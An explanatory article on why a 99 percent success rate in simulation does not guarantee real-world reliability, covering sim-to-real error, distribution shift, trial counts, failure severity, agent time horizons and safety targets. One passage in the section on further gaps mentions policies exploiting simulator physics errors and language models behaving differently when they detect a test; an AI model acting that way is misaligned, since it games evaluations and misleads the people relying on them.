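# Does a 99 percent success rate in simulation justify confidence in real-world deployment of AI systems?

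## What does a 99 percent success rate in simulation measure?

Developers of robots, driverless cars, medical software and chatbots usually test a system in an artificial environment before they deploy it in the real world, and they usually report the result as a percentage. A 99 percent success rate in simulation is the share of successes in that test. Treating it as a forecast that the system will succeed 99 times in 100 in real use requires an inference from the test to the real world. The system may do better in real use, about as well, or far worse.

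### The terms

A trial is one attempt at a task, which a scoring rule marks as a success or a failure. The success rate is the share of trials that succeed, and the failure rate is the rest.

A simulation is an artificial environment in which testers run a system instead of putting it to real use. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines a robotics simulation as a computational approximation of the real world. One part of the simulation computes how the robot and the objects around it move after each action, and the other computes what the robot's sensors would then register. For a chatbot, the environment is a conversation in which a second language model plays the user.

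A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. LIBERO, for example, is a benchmark of simulated jobs for a robot arm. According to *RoboSeed* (2026), a robot-control model named ABot-M0 completed 500 of 500 trials in one group of LIBERO tasks and 487 and 488 of 500 in two others. The same model, with no further training, then attempted altered versions of the tasks, some of them with reworded instructions. In the group where it had been perfect it now completed 2,100 of 2,518 trials, or 83.4 percent. The robot never left the simulator. What changed was the mix of situations. (The comparison is a little rough, since each standard task ran 50 times and each altered version once.)

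Every success rate is measured on a particular mix of situations. The test distribution describes which situations appear in the trials and how often. The deployment distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, describes the same for real use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that ordinary accuracy testing assumes the test set represents this profile. The assumption often fails because developers like to collect balanced data, with plenty of examples of every category, while in real use some categories occur more often than others.

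*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It warns that the two can differ meaningfully. Even the second figure is not enough to predict how accurate the model will be for a user, whose questions may not resemble the benchmark's at all.

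### From the simulated rate to the real one

Suppose a warehouse robot moves items from shelves to shipping crates. It completes 990 of 1,000 simulated jobs, and its owner plans to give it 10,000 real jobs a day. If the 1 percent failure rate carried over, staff would have to deal with about 100 failed jobs a day.

To see when it carries over, sort the jobs into situation types and call a type *s*. Let p(s) be the share of simulated jobs of that type and q(s) its share of real jobs. Let f_sim(s) be the robot's failure rate on that type in the simulator and f_real(s) its failure rate on the same type in reality. With Σ for the sum over all types, the two overall failure rates are:

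Simulated failure rate = Σ p(s) × f_sim(s)

Real failure rate = Σ q(s) × f_real(s)

Now subtract the first from the second, and add and take away the same quantity, Σ p(s) × f_real(s), which is how often the robot would fail if reality served up exactly the test mix. The terms regroup into two sums:

Real − simulated = Σ p(s) × [f_real(s) − f_sim(s)] + Σ [q(s) − p(s)] × f_real(s)

This equation is exact. The first sum is the simulator's error, which roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. It measures how differently the same situations, in the same proportions, turn out in reality. The second sum is the effect of distribution shift, the difference between the test and deployment distributions.

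For example, suppose the warehouse holds only rigid boxes and soft bags. Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, so a simulator could plausibly model the boxes correctly and the bags incorrectly. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Share of simulated jobs, p | Share of real jobs, q | Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
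| Rigid box | 80% | 70% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Soft bag | 20% | 30% | 3% | 10% |

In simulation the robot fails on 4 of 800 boxes and 6 of 200 bags, or 10 jobs in 1,000, which gives the advertised 99 percent success rate. In reality it fails on 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.35 percent of jobs, or 335 a day, which is 235 more than forecast. The simulator puts the failure rate for bags at 3 percent when it is really 10, and this error accounts for 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 percentage points, or 140 of the extra failures a day. The other 95 come from the shift in the mix of jobs from 20 percent bags to 30 percent, which adds −0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 points.

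The total of 235 extra failures doesn't depend on the accounting method, but its division into 140 from shift and 95 from the simulator's error partly does. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the reverse method, counting the shift at the old failure rates and the changed behaviour under the new mix. This attributes 25 of the extra failures to shift and 210 to the simulator's error. The 70 jobs that change category have both causes, because they come from the additional bags and the robot fails on them at a rate that the simulator missed.

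Their version is useful in practice because an owner who learns the real mix of boxes and bags can reweight the old simulation results, without running another trial, and raise the forecast from 100 failures a day to 125. The forecast will still leave out the other 210 daily failures until someone improves the simulator or tests the robot on real bags.

The version above has the separate advantage of covering situations that nobody simulated. Suppose one real job in 500 involves a leaking bottle, no simulated job does, and the robot always fails on it. That is 20 failures a day, in a situation that has no simulated failure rate. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) build their method around this problem in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They compare the two failure rates only over a shared mix of situations that occur in both settings, which gives three terms instead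 of two. If the shared mix is the test mix, one term vanishes and the two sums above remain, with the leaking bottles entirely in the second.

Cai and colleagues also show that the division helps in choosing a fix. A model that predicted employment from demographic data was 70 percent accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61 percent accurate in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already less accurate, in which case retraining on reweighted West Virginia data could help. Or people with the same demographics might have different job prospects in Maryland, in which case developers may have to collect new data there.

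Simulation can also underestimate real-world success. In one set of paired robot trials in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), the success rate was 93.2 percent in simulation and 98.3 percent in reality. Some testers also choose a harsh mix of test cases on purpose. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes 30 simulated users, built by crossing five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational intents, that are meant to stress chatbots, not to represent the variety of real patients. The failure rate from such a test would be a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary users, and probably too high.

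### Three further gaps

Simulator error and distribution shift are two of five gaps between a simulation score and real-world reliability. The identity also depends on the failure rates and on what counts as a "failure", and neither can safely be taken as given.

One problem is too few trials. If a simulator produces ten failures in 1,000 jobs, a second run of 1,000 might produce six or fifteen. A confidence interval, a range computed from the trials, shows how far the true rate may lie from the observed one. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit evaluations of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials. A score of 99 percent is impossible with 60 trials, because one failure gives 98.3 percent and none gives 100.

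The scoring rule can also miss what matters. If the rule for the warehouse robot is "the item ends up in the crate", a crushed item counts as a success. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, argue that a bare success-or-failure mark often misses much of a robot's performance. They would also record the share of sub-tasks completed, the smoothness and duration of the movement, and the kind of failure, to distinguish a robot that never gets hold of an object from one that lifts it and drops it. Improving the simulator's physics does not fix a bad scoring rule.

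The last gap arises when a system acts differently in tests than in deployment. Aljalbout and colleagues describe control policies (the programs that choose a robot's actions) that do very well in simulation by exploiting errors in its physics. A language model may also act differently because it detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Both effects belong in the first sum, since they make f_real(s) differ from f_sim(s), but they are listed separately because the cause lies in the system as well as the simulator. An engineer can measure the friction of a plastic bag and correct the simulator, but a system that responds to signs of a test may keep doing so even when the friction model is accurate.

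### What an average leaves out

Even if all five gaps were closed, so that 99 percent in simulation meant 99 percent in the warehouse, an owner would still not know how serious the failures would be. An item left on the shelf, which a worker picks up a minute later, counts as one failure, and so does a crate dropped on the worker. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example with a traffic light classifier. Labeling a red light green is dangerous and labeling a green light red is annoying, but both count equally toward the error rate.

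In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that the mean success rates used to evaluate AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) do not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. Using an approach from safety engineering, they calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the product from 1. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

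This is an improvement, but it is still an average. An agent that breaks a rule in 4 percent of tasks, always with low severity, scores 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks a rule in 1 percent of tasks, always with the highest severity. Few owners would consider the two equally good. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because including it would obscure cases where an agent behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent.

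An average can also hide who bears the failures. The warehouse's overall failure rate is 3.35 percent, but customers who order boxes see one failure in 200, while customers who order bags see one in 10.

### What simulation is good for

Simulation is still the best available way to test for many purposes. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and a simulated robot's collisions cause no real damage. Testers can also restore a scene exactly and try two versions of a system on it, which the randomness of the physical world rules out. Automated benchmarks offer similar advantages for testing language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

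Simulation can also cover situations that real tests cannot. Waymo (2026), the driverless-car company, says that its simulator can generate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, events almost impossible to capture at scale on real roads. Other situations are common enough but would be unethical to stage. For example, it would be wrong to give an untested chatbot to suicidal people to see how it responds. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used simulated users instead, had clinicians rate the conversations for safety, and examined how realistic the simulated users were. Such a test can expose a dangerous response before any patient receives it, even if the share of dangerous responses in the test does not predict their share in real use.

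An imperfect simulator can still be informative. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the differences between simulation and the real world from the difference in how a given robot performs in each. Engineers cannot eliminate the differences between the environments, but a robot that tolerates variation may succeed in both. Its simulated score is then close to its real-world score, even though the simulator is wrong in many details.

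Regulators now treat simulation as one kind of evidence among several. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. They must also show that their virtual tools meet strict credibility criteria, and must monitor how the vehicles perform once they are on the road.

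## Is one failure in a hundred few or many?

Suppose the warehouse robot fails at 1 percent of its real jobs, just as it did in simulation. Whether that is good enough depends mostly on how often the robot acts and how serious a failure is.

A deployed system's exposure is the number of times it acts. The warehouse robot's 100 failures a day add up to 36,500 a year. A robot with the same failure rate that did ten jobs a day would fail about once every ten days.

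If a system does 10,000 jobs a day with a 1 percent failure rate, and the failures are independent, it will usually fail between 80 and 120 times a day, and the owner can hire enough staff to deal with that. But failures often share a cause. A faulty software update that ruined every job on one day in 100 would also produce an average failure rate of 1 percent, but all 10,000 failures would happen on the same day.

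### Chains of steps

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to succeed. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 90 percent for ten steps and 37 percent for 100. To complete 99 percent of its 100-step jobs, a robot would have to get each step right 99.99 percent of the time.

This product rule assumes that nobody repairs errors, so it often underestimates how many jobs succeed. Suppose a sensor detects nine out of ten failed steps and the robot then gets one more try. A step now fails for good only if the sensor misses the failure (0.1 percent of the time) or the second try also fails (about 0.01 percent). That lowers the failure rate to 0.11 percent per step, and the robot completes 90 percent of its 100-step jobs instead of 37 percent.

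The rule also assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. If one crate in 100 has a damaged barcode that makes the robot fail at every step, and the robot never fails otherwise, then each step has a 99 percent success rate. So does the whole job, however many steps it has.

Dependence between steps can also push the success rate of a whole task below what the product rule implies. An agent that misreads a file at step 3 may base the next 20 steps on the mistake. If the testers measured each step from a clean start, their figure of 99 percent per step is too high for steps that follow an error.

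### The break-even rule

Let B be the benefit of a success, L the loss from a failure and f the failure rate. On average, one job is worth:

(1 − f) × B − f × L

Deployment pays if this is above zero. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

f < B / (B + L)

| Loss per failure | Highest failure rate that breaks even | Average value of a job at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10B | 9.1% | +0.89B |
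| 99B | 1% | 0 |
| 1,000B | 0.1% | −9.01B |

A 99 percent success rate is enough if and only if the loss from a failure is less than 99 times the gain from a success. A misplaced box of tissues probably meets that condition. But if each success gains B and each failure loses 1,000B, a robot making 10,000 attempts a day gains 9,900B from its successes and loses 100,000B from its failures.

L is hard to estimate because it averages over every kind of failure, including kinds that no test has yet produced. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), it is common for most of an AI agent's failures to be benign and a few to be catastrophic. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost B each, and the other one costs a million times B. An owner who examines ten failures from a simulation will almost certainly see only failures that cost B, estimate L at about B, and conclude that the robot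 would make money even at a 40 percent failure rate. The true average loss is about 1,001B, so the robot loses money at any failure rate above about 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, it causes a catastrophe every ten days.

An owner can also lower L by having a person review the output before it takes effect. Failures the reviewer catches then take only time to correct, though those the reviewer misses can still do harm. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to this kind of review. They think an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

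Reviewing everything is expensive, so the owner might prefer the robot to hand over only the jobs it is unsure about. Suppose it hands staff 500 of its 10,000 daily jobs, including 95 of the 100 it would have failed. It then attempts 9,500 jobs and fails five. If each failure loses 1,000B, it comes out 4,495B ahead each day, before the cost of the staff. If the 500 jobs include only 80 of the 100 failures, it loses 10,520B. In both cases the robot would succeed 99 percent of the time if it attempted all 10,000 jobs, so the difference comes from how well it can tell which jobs it will fail.

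So far the alternative to deployment has been to leave the jobs undone, but usually a person would do them. Let h be the person's failure rate and c the amount by which the robot is cheaper per job. The robot is the better choice if:

f − h < c / (B + L)

With L = 10B and a saving of 0.1B per job, the robot can fail up to 0.9 percentage points more often than the worker it replaces. With L = 1,000B, the margin shrinks to 0.01 points, so the robot has to be almost exactly as reliable as the worker.

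A serious objection to using this rule alone is that it adds up benefits and losses regardless of who gets them. If the owner collects B while a warehouse worker suffers most of L, an owner who counts only their own gains and losses will approve deployments that are bad overall. Many people would also reject a deployment that regularly kills someone, however large its benefits. This is one reason to set a separate limit on the most dangerous failures, as safety engineers do.

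### Targets for dangerous failures

Rabanser and colleagues list some of these ceilings. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. SIL 4 is the strictest level in the international standard for functional safety, which covers automatic protective systems such as emergency shutdowns. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as one dangerous failure in 100,000. For systems that rarely have to act, the standard's usual SIL 4 band runs from one failure in 100,000 demands to one in 10,000. Even one in 10,000 is 100 times lower than a 1 percent failure rate.

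These limits apply only to dangerous failures, so a robot that fails at 1 percent of its jobs doesn't necessarily break them. Suppose one in 10,000 of its failures injures somebody. That makes one injury per million jobs, which sounds excellent, but at 10,000 jobs a day it means an injury every 100 days, or every 2,400 hours of round-the-clock work. The aviation target is about 400,000 times stricter. A warehouse may not need an airliner's target, since a falling crate cannot kill 200 people, but it does need a separate limit on injuries. (Proving that such a rate is low enough is another difficulty.)

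Human reliability is another possible standard. The forum post *Humans are very reliable agents* gives rough estimates of it. For example, cosmetic surgery on healthy patients kills about one patient in 300,000. If a typical operation gives the surgeon 200 chances to make a fatal mistake, surgeons avoid each one about 99.999998 percent of the time.

The comparison with a 99 percent success rate is less certain than the human estimates make it look. The figure of 200 chances is a guess, and doubling it would halve the estimated error rate. Commenters on the post also object that surgery used to be much deadlier and became safe through better tools, procedures and training, so its reliability comes from the whole system around the surgeon. Others point out that most human mistakes are harmless because the next decision corrects them, as when a driver drifts out of lane and steers back. The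 estimates count only mistakes that nobody corrected in time, whereas a robot's 1 percent may include every item it left on the shelf.

### Long tasks

An AI agent that writes software also works through a chain of steps, but nobody knows how many. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures the length of the chain by the time a human would need for the task. The data come from METR, a research organisation that tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. METR summarises an agent's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80 percent and 99 percent horizons are the task lengths at which it succeeds 80 percent and 99 percent of the time.

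Ord's hypothesis is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every human-minute of a task, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines exponentially with length, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does, and the 50 percent horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, for a task of length t and a 50 percent horizon of T₅₀:

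Success rate = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

To find the horizon for any other success rate p, set the left side equal to p and solve for t:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This makes the 80 percent horizon 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon 0.0145 times, or about one seventieth. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks that take a person 52 seconds.

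A constant hazard rate fits METR's measurements only approximately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considers within the margin of error. But other models deviate in the same direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, reports 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, while a constant hazard rate implies they would be about three times shorter.

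The gap persists in METR's May 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours is at least five times its 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The exact ratio is uncertain because METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But the constant-hazard model would require a 50 percent horizon of under ten hours.

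One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord came to favour this view in 2026, as Zhao recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Zhao objects that METR's curves cannot establish it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern.

To see why, imagine that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 90 percent and each hour of a hard one with probability 50 percent, so the hazard rate is constant within every task. On one-hour tasks its average success rate is 70 percent. If every task had the same hazard rate, the agent would succeed on 49 percent of two-hour tasks and 24 percent of four-hour tasks, but the actual averages are 53 and 36 percent. The agent seems to become more reliable as tasks go on because its successes on long tasks come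 mostly from the easy ones.

To solve this, Zhao proposes running the same task more than once. If the hazard rate within each task is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. In the example, the agent succeeds both times on 53 percent of the one-hour tasks, which matches its success rate on two-hour tasks. If tasks were riskiest at the start, two fresh starts would be harder than one long run, and the agent would succeed both times on fewer than 53 percent of the one-hour tasks.

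In METR's data, Zhao found no model that clearly showed a declining hazard rate. Five frontier models in the older version of the task set repeated their successes more often than a constant or declining rate would allow. In the newer version, this result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The older result could mean that the risk of failure rises during a task, or that human working time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. The analysis also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued, and METR's data cannot confirm either assumption.

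This dispute matters for anyone who wants to extrapolate to 99 percent. METR says in its paper that its data are too limited to measure horizons confidently even at 95 percent. If Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon is 16 hours, Ord's formula puts its 99 percent horizon at 14 minutes. The same formula gives eight minutes if it starts from the 80 percent horizon. The S-shaped curve that METR fits to its data, drawn through both points, gives about four minutes. All three figures are extrapolations, not measurements, but each is a very small fraction of 16 hours.

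People also fell far short of 99 percent on these tasks. Ord reads METR's chart of human performance as showing about 50 percent success on tasks of an hour and a half. On longer tasks, human success fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate implies. It was still above 20 percent at 12 hours, where the formula gives 6 percent. Perhaps people are better at repairing their earlier mistakes. Ord notes that mixing testers of different ability could also produce this pattern, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

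### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs are also useful because a user who asks for the same thing every day wants it to work every day. Researchers use both pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k tries, and pass^k, the share that it solves in all k.

Two chatbots can both answer 99 percent of questions correctly but fail in different ways. One has a 99 percent chance of being right on every question. The other is always right on 99 questions in 100 and always wrong on the remaining one. If each question is asked four times, the first chatbot gets about 96 percent of the questions right every time and almost all of them right at least once. For the second, both figures are 99 percent.

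These chatbots need different remedies. Asking the first one again may produce a correct answer, provided somebody can recognise a wrong one. Repeating the question doesn't help with the second, but its developers can block the question that makes it fail once they find it.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran such tests on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent may have to change a booking or issue a refund. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

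Each agent attempted every task five times. If a model had a setting for randomness in word choice, the researchers set it to zero, which left only sources of variation such as rounding errors and server load. They scored outcome consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate, and averaging over the tasks. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

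Consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of approaching a task and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute to this result, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five scores as high as one that succeeds every time.

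The team also reworded each task five ways and deliberately made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20 percent. Most agents handled these faults well, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording. Over the 24 months the models span, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

A robot that hands over doubtful jobs has to recognize which jobs it is likely to fail. Newer models' stated confidence is closer to their average success rate, but on the GAIA benchmark they have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest are worse. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence on every task and succeeds at 90 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help its owner decide which tasks to check.

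The study covers only two benchmarks and uses one agent software setup on each, so the models could rank differently elsewhere. A larger set of much easier questions shows a similar gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. To pass a family under the strict measure, a model has to be consistently right across both variants and repeated runs.

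The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. They passed every family under the lenient measure, which requires only one success in several tries. Under the strict measure, they passed 80.5 to 92.4 percent of families, averaging 85.8 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, ahead of every model from Google, whose researchers built the test.

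These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They did this to avoid questions that every model already answers perfectly. The exam does show that a model can score 98 percent on single tries and still give inconsistent answers on far more than 2 percent of simple tasks.

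### The cost of another nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines: 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. The robot whose failures cost 1,000B needs about one more nine to break even. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, calls this progress a "march of nines", in which each nine takes about as much work as the one before. *Humans are very reliable agents* makes much the same claim. If they are right, going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes about as much work as going from 90 to 99, even though it removes only nine failures per 1,000 jobs instead of 90. This is a rule of thumb from practitioners, and neither Karpathy nor the post gives a measurement of the work involved.

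Ord's model implies a similar pattern in time instead of effort. If the hazard rate is constant, each nine beyond the second divides the length of task an agent can do at that reliability by ten. Making up that factor of ten takes about two years if task horizons double every seven months, the pace METR originally measured, or 13 months if they double every four. Both figures depend on the constant hazard rate, which METR's measurements fit only loosely, and on the trend continuing.

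Progress on easy questions may be quicker. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant improvement on the exam within six months, although the exam's developers had picked the questions because earlier models failed them.

An owner can sometimes make a system more reliable, say from 99 to 99.9 percent, by giving it less to do, without a better model. *Humans are very reliable agents* gives a first-hand example from work on an AI for the McDonald's drive-through, where a single offensive remark to a customer could make the news. The language model was not allowed to generate any text, and people approved every line of dialogue in advance.

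## How many trials does a claim about rare failures need?

So far the robot's failure rate has been a known number. In practice its owner has only a count, such as 10 failures in 1,000 simulated jobs, and has to infer the rate from it. A few thousand trials are enough to estimate a rate near 1 percent well. If a failure can kill someone, the acceptable rate may be so low that nobody could run enough trials outside a simulator to verify it.

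### What a count of failures shows

Suppose for now that the simulator is perfect and that every job is an independent random draw from the real mix of jobs. If the robot fails once in 100 jobs, the exact binomial method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.4 percent for its true failure rate. At the lower rate, the robot would have only a 2.5 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 jobs, and at the higher rate, it would have only a 2.5 percent chance of failing at most once.

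| Test result | 95 percent interval for the failure rate | Failures a day in 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 3 to 545 |
| 10 failures in 1,000 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 48 to 183 |
| 100 failures in 10,000 | 0.81% to 1.21% | 81 to 121 |

All three results are 99 percent success rates, but with only the first, the owner wouldn't know whether to hire one person or a department to clean up after the robot.

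The precision depends on the number of failures more than on the number of trials. A count of k rare failures has a standard error of about √k, so its relative error is 1/√k, which is 10 percent for 100 failures. At a 1 percent failure rate, 100 failures take 10,000 trials. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a language model's failure rate of one in 100,000 to the same precision takes about ten million queries. (They also propose a cheaper method, which concentrates on the inputs where the model tends to fail.)

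### The rule of three

An owner who worries about a dangerous failure mostly wants an upper limit on its rate, and hopes to see no such failure in the test at all. If the true rate is f, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time solves:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so:

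f ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A perfect score on 100 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent. Showing that the robot succeeds at least 99 percent of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. A bound of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials, and a bound of one injury per million jobs takes three million, or 300 days of work on the real warehouse floor.

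If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and a bound of one in 10,000 would take 47,000 trials. If two fail, it becomes 6.3, and the same bound would take 63,000.

A robot that is better than the owner requires can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the rate the owner allows, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need to be about 28 times better than the owner requires.

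When a failure occurs, the developers will want to fix its cause, but the earlier trials will then have tested an older version of the robot. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software. Fixes sometimes introduce new faults, so developers can't assume that the fixed robot would repeat the earlier successes.

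### Repeated scenarios

The n in these formulas is the number of independent trials, and a test suite can contain far fewer of those than runs. Suppose a tester builds 50 warehouse scenarios and runs each one 20 times with small random variations, for a total of 1,000 runs. An awkwardly placed shelf may cause most of the runs in one scenario to fail, while the robot never fails in another, so a second run of the same scenario partly repeats what the tester learned from the first.

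The correlation ρ between two runs of the same scenario measures this overlap. It is 0 if they resemble each other no more than runs of different scenarios do, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. If a single run has variance σ², the number of failures in m runs of one scenario has variance:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

Independent runs would have only the first term, so correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of trials by this factor gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.5:

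1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95

Ten failures in these 1,000 trials leave the owner about as uncertain about the failure rate as one failure in 100 independent trials would. Running each scenario 2,000 times instead of 20 would hardly help, because the 50 scenarios can never provide more information than 50/ρ = 100 independent trials. Running 1,000 different scenarios once each would provide as much information as 1,000 independent trials.

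The robot model that completed 500 of 500 LIBERO trials ran ten tasks 50 times each. The rule of three puts its failure rate on those ten tasks below 0.6 percent, but this bound doesn't apply to other tasks.

Language model failures also cluster. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about a juggler, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, made about 82 percent of its errors on variants where two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. Drawing a new variant at random for every trial still gives an unbiased average, but a tester who picks 50 variants and repeats them might include none with two sevenths, and would then see almost no errors however many times the tests ran.

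A test with no failures also gives no direct estimate of ρ, so the tester has to assume something about it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats the dependence between runs as a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the run before it failed. The tester states in advance how confident they are that failures tend to follow one another.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

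The strictest safety targets require an impractical number of trials, but they can be justified. At a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

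In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long it would take to test a flight computer against a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They assume that the computer has the same small chance of failing on every input. A computer that just meets the target would then run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing ten computers at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. If the chance of failure changed during the flight, testing would take longer.

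Engineers have tried to get around this by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving faults that each cause a failure very rarely.

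Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, in an experiment Butler and Finelli describe, they found many more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Testers also can't establish independence for very reliable programs. Butler and Finelli point out that if the versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure.

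The best-known version of the argument concerns driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They treated each mile as an independent trial with a constant failure rate, and imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

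| What the test must show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The failure rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
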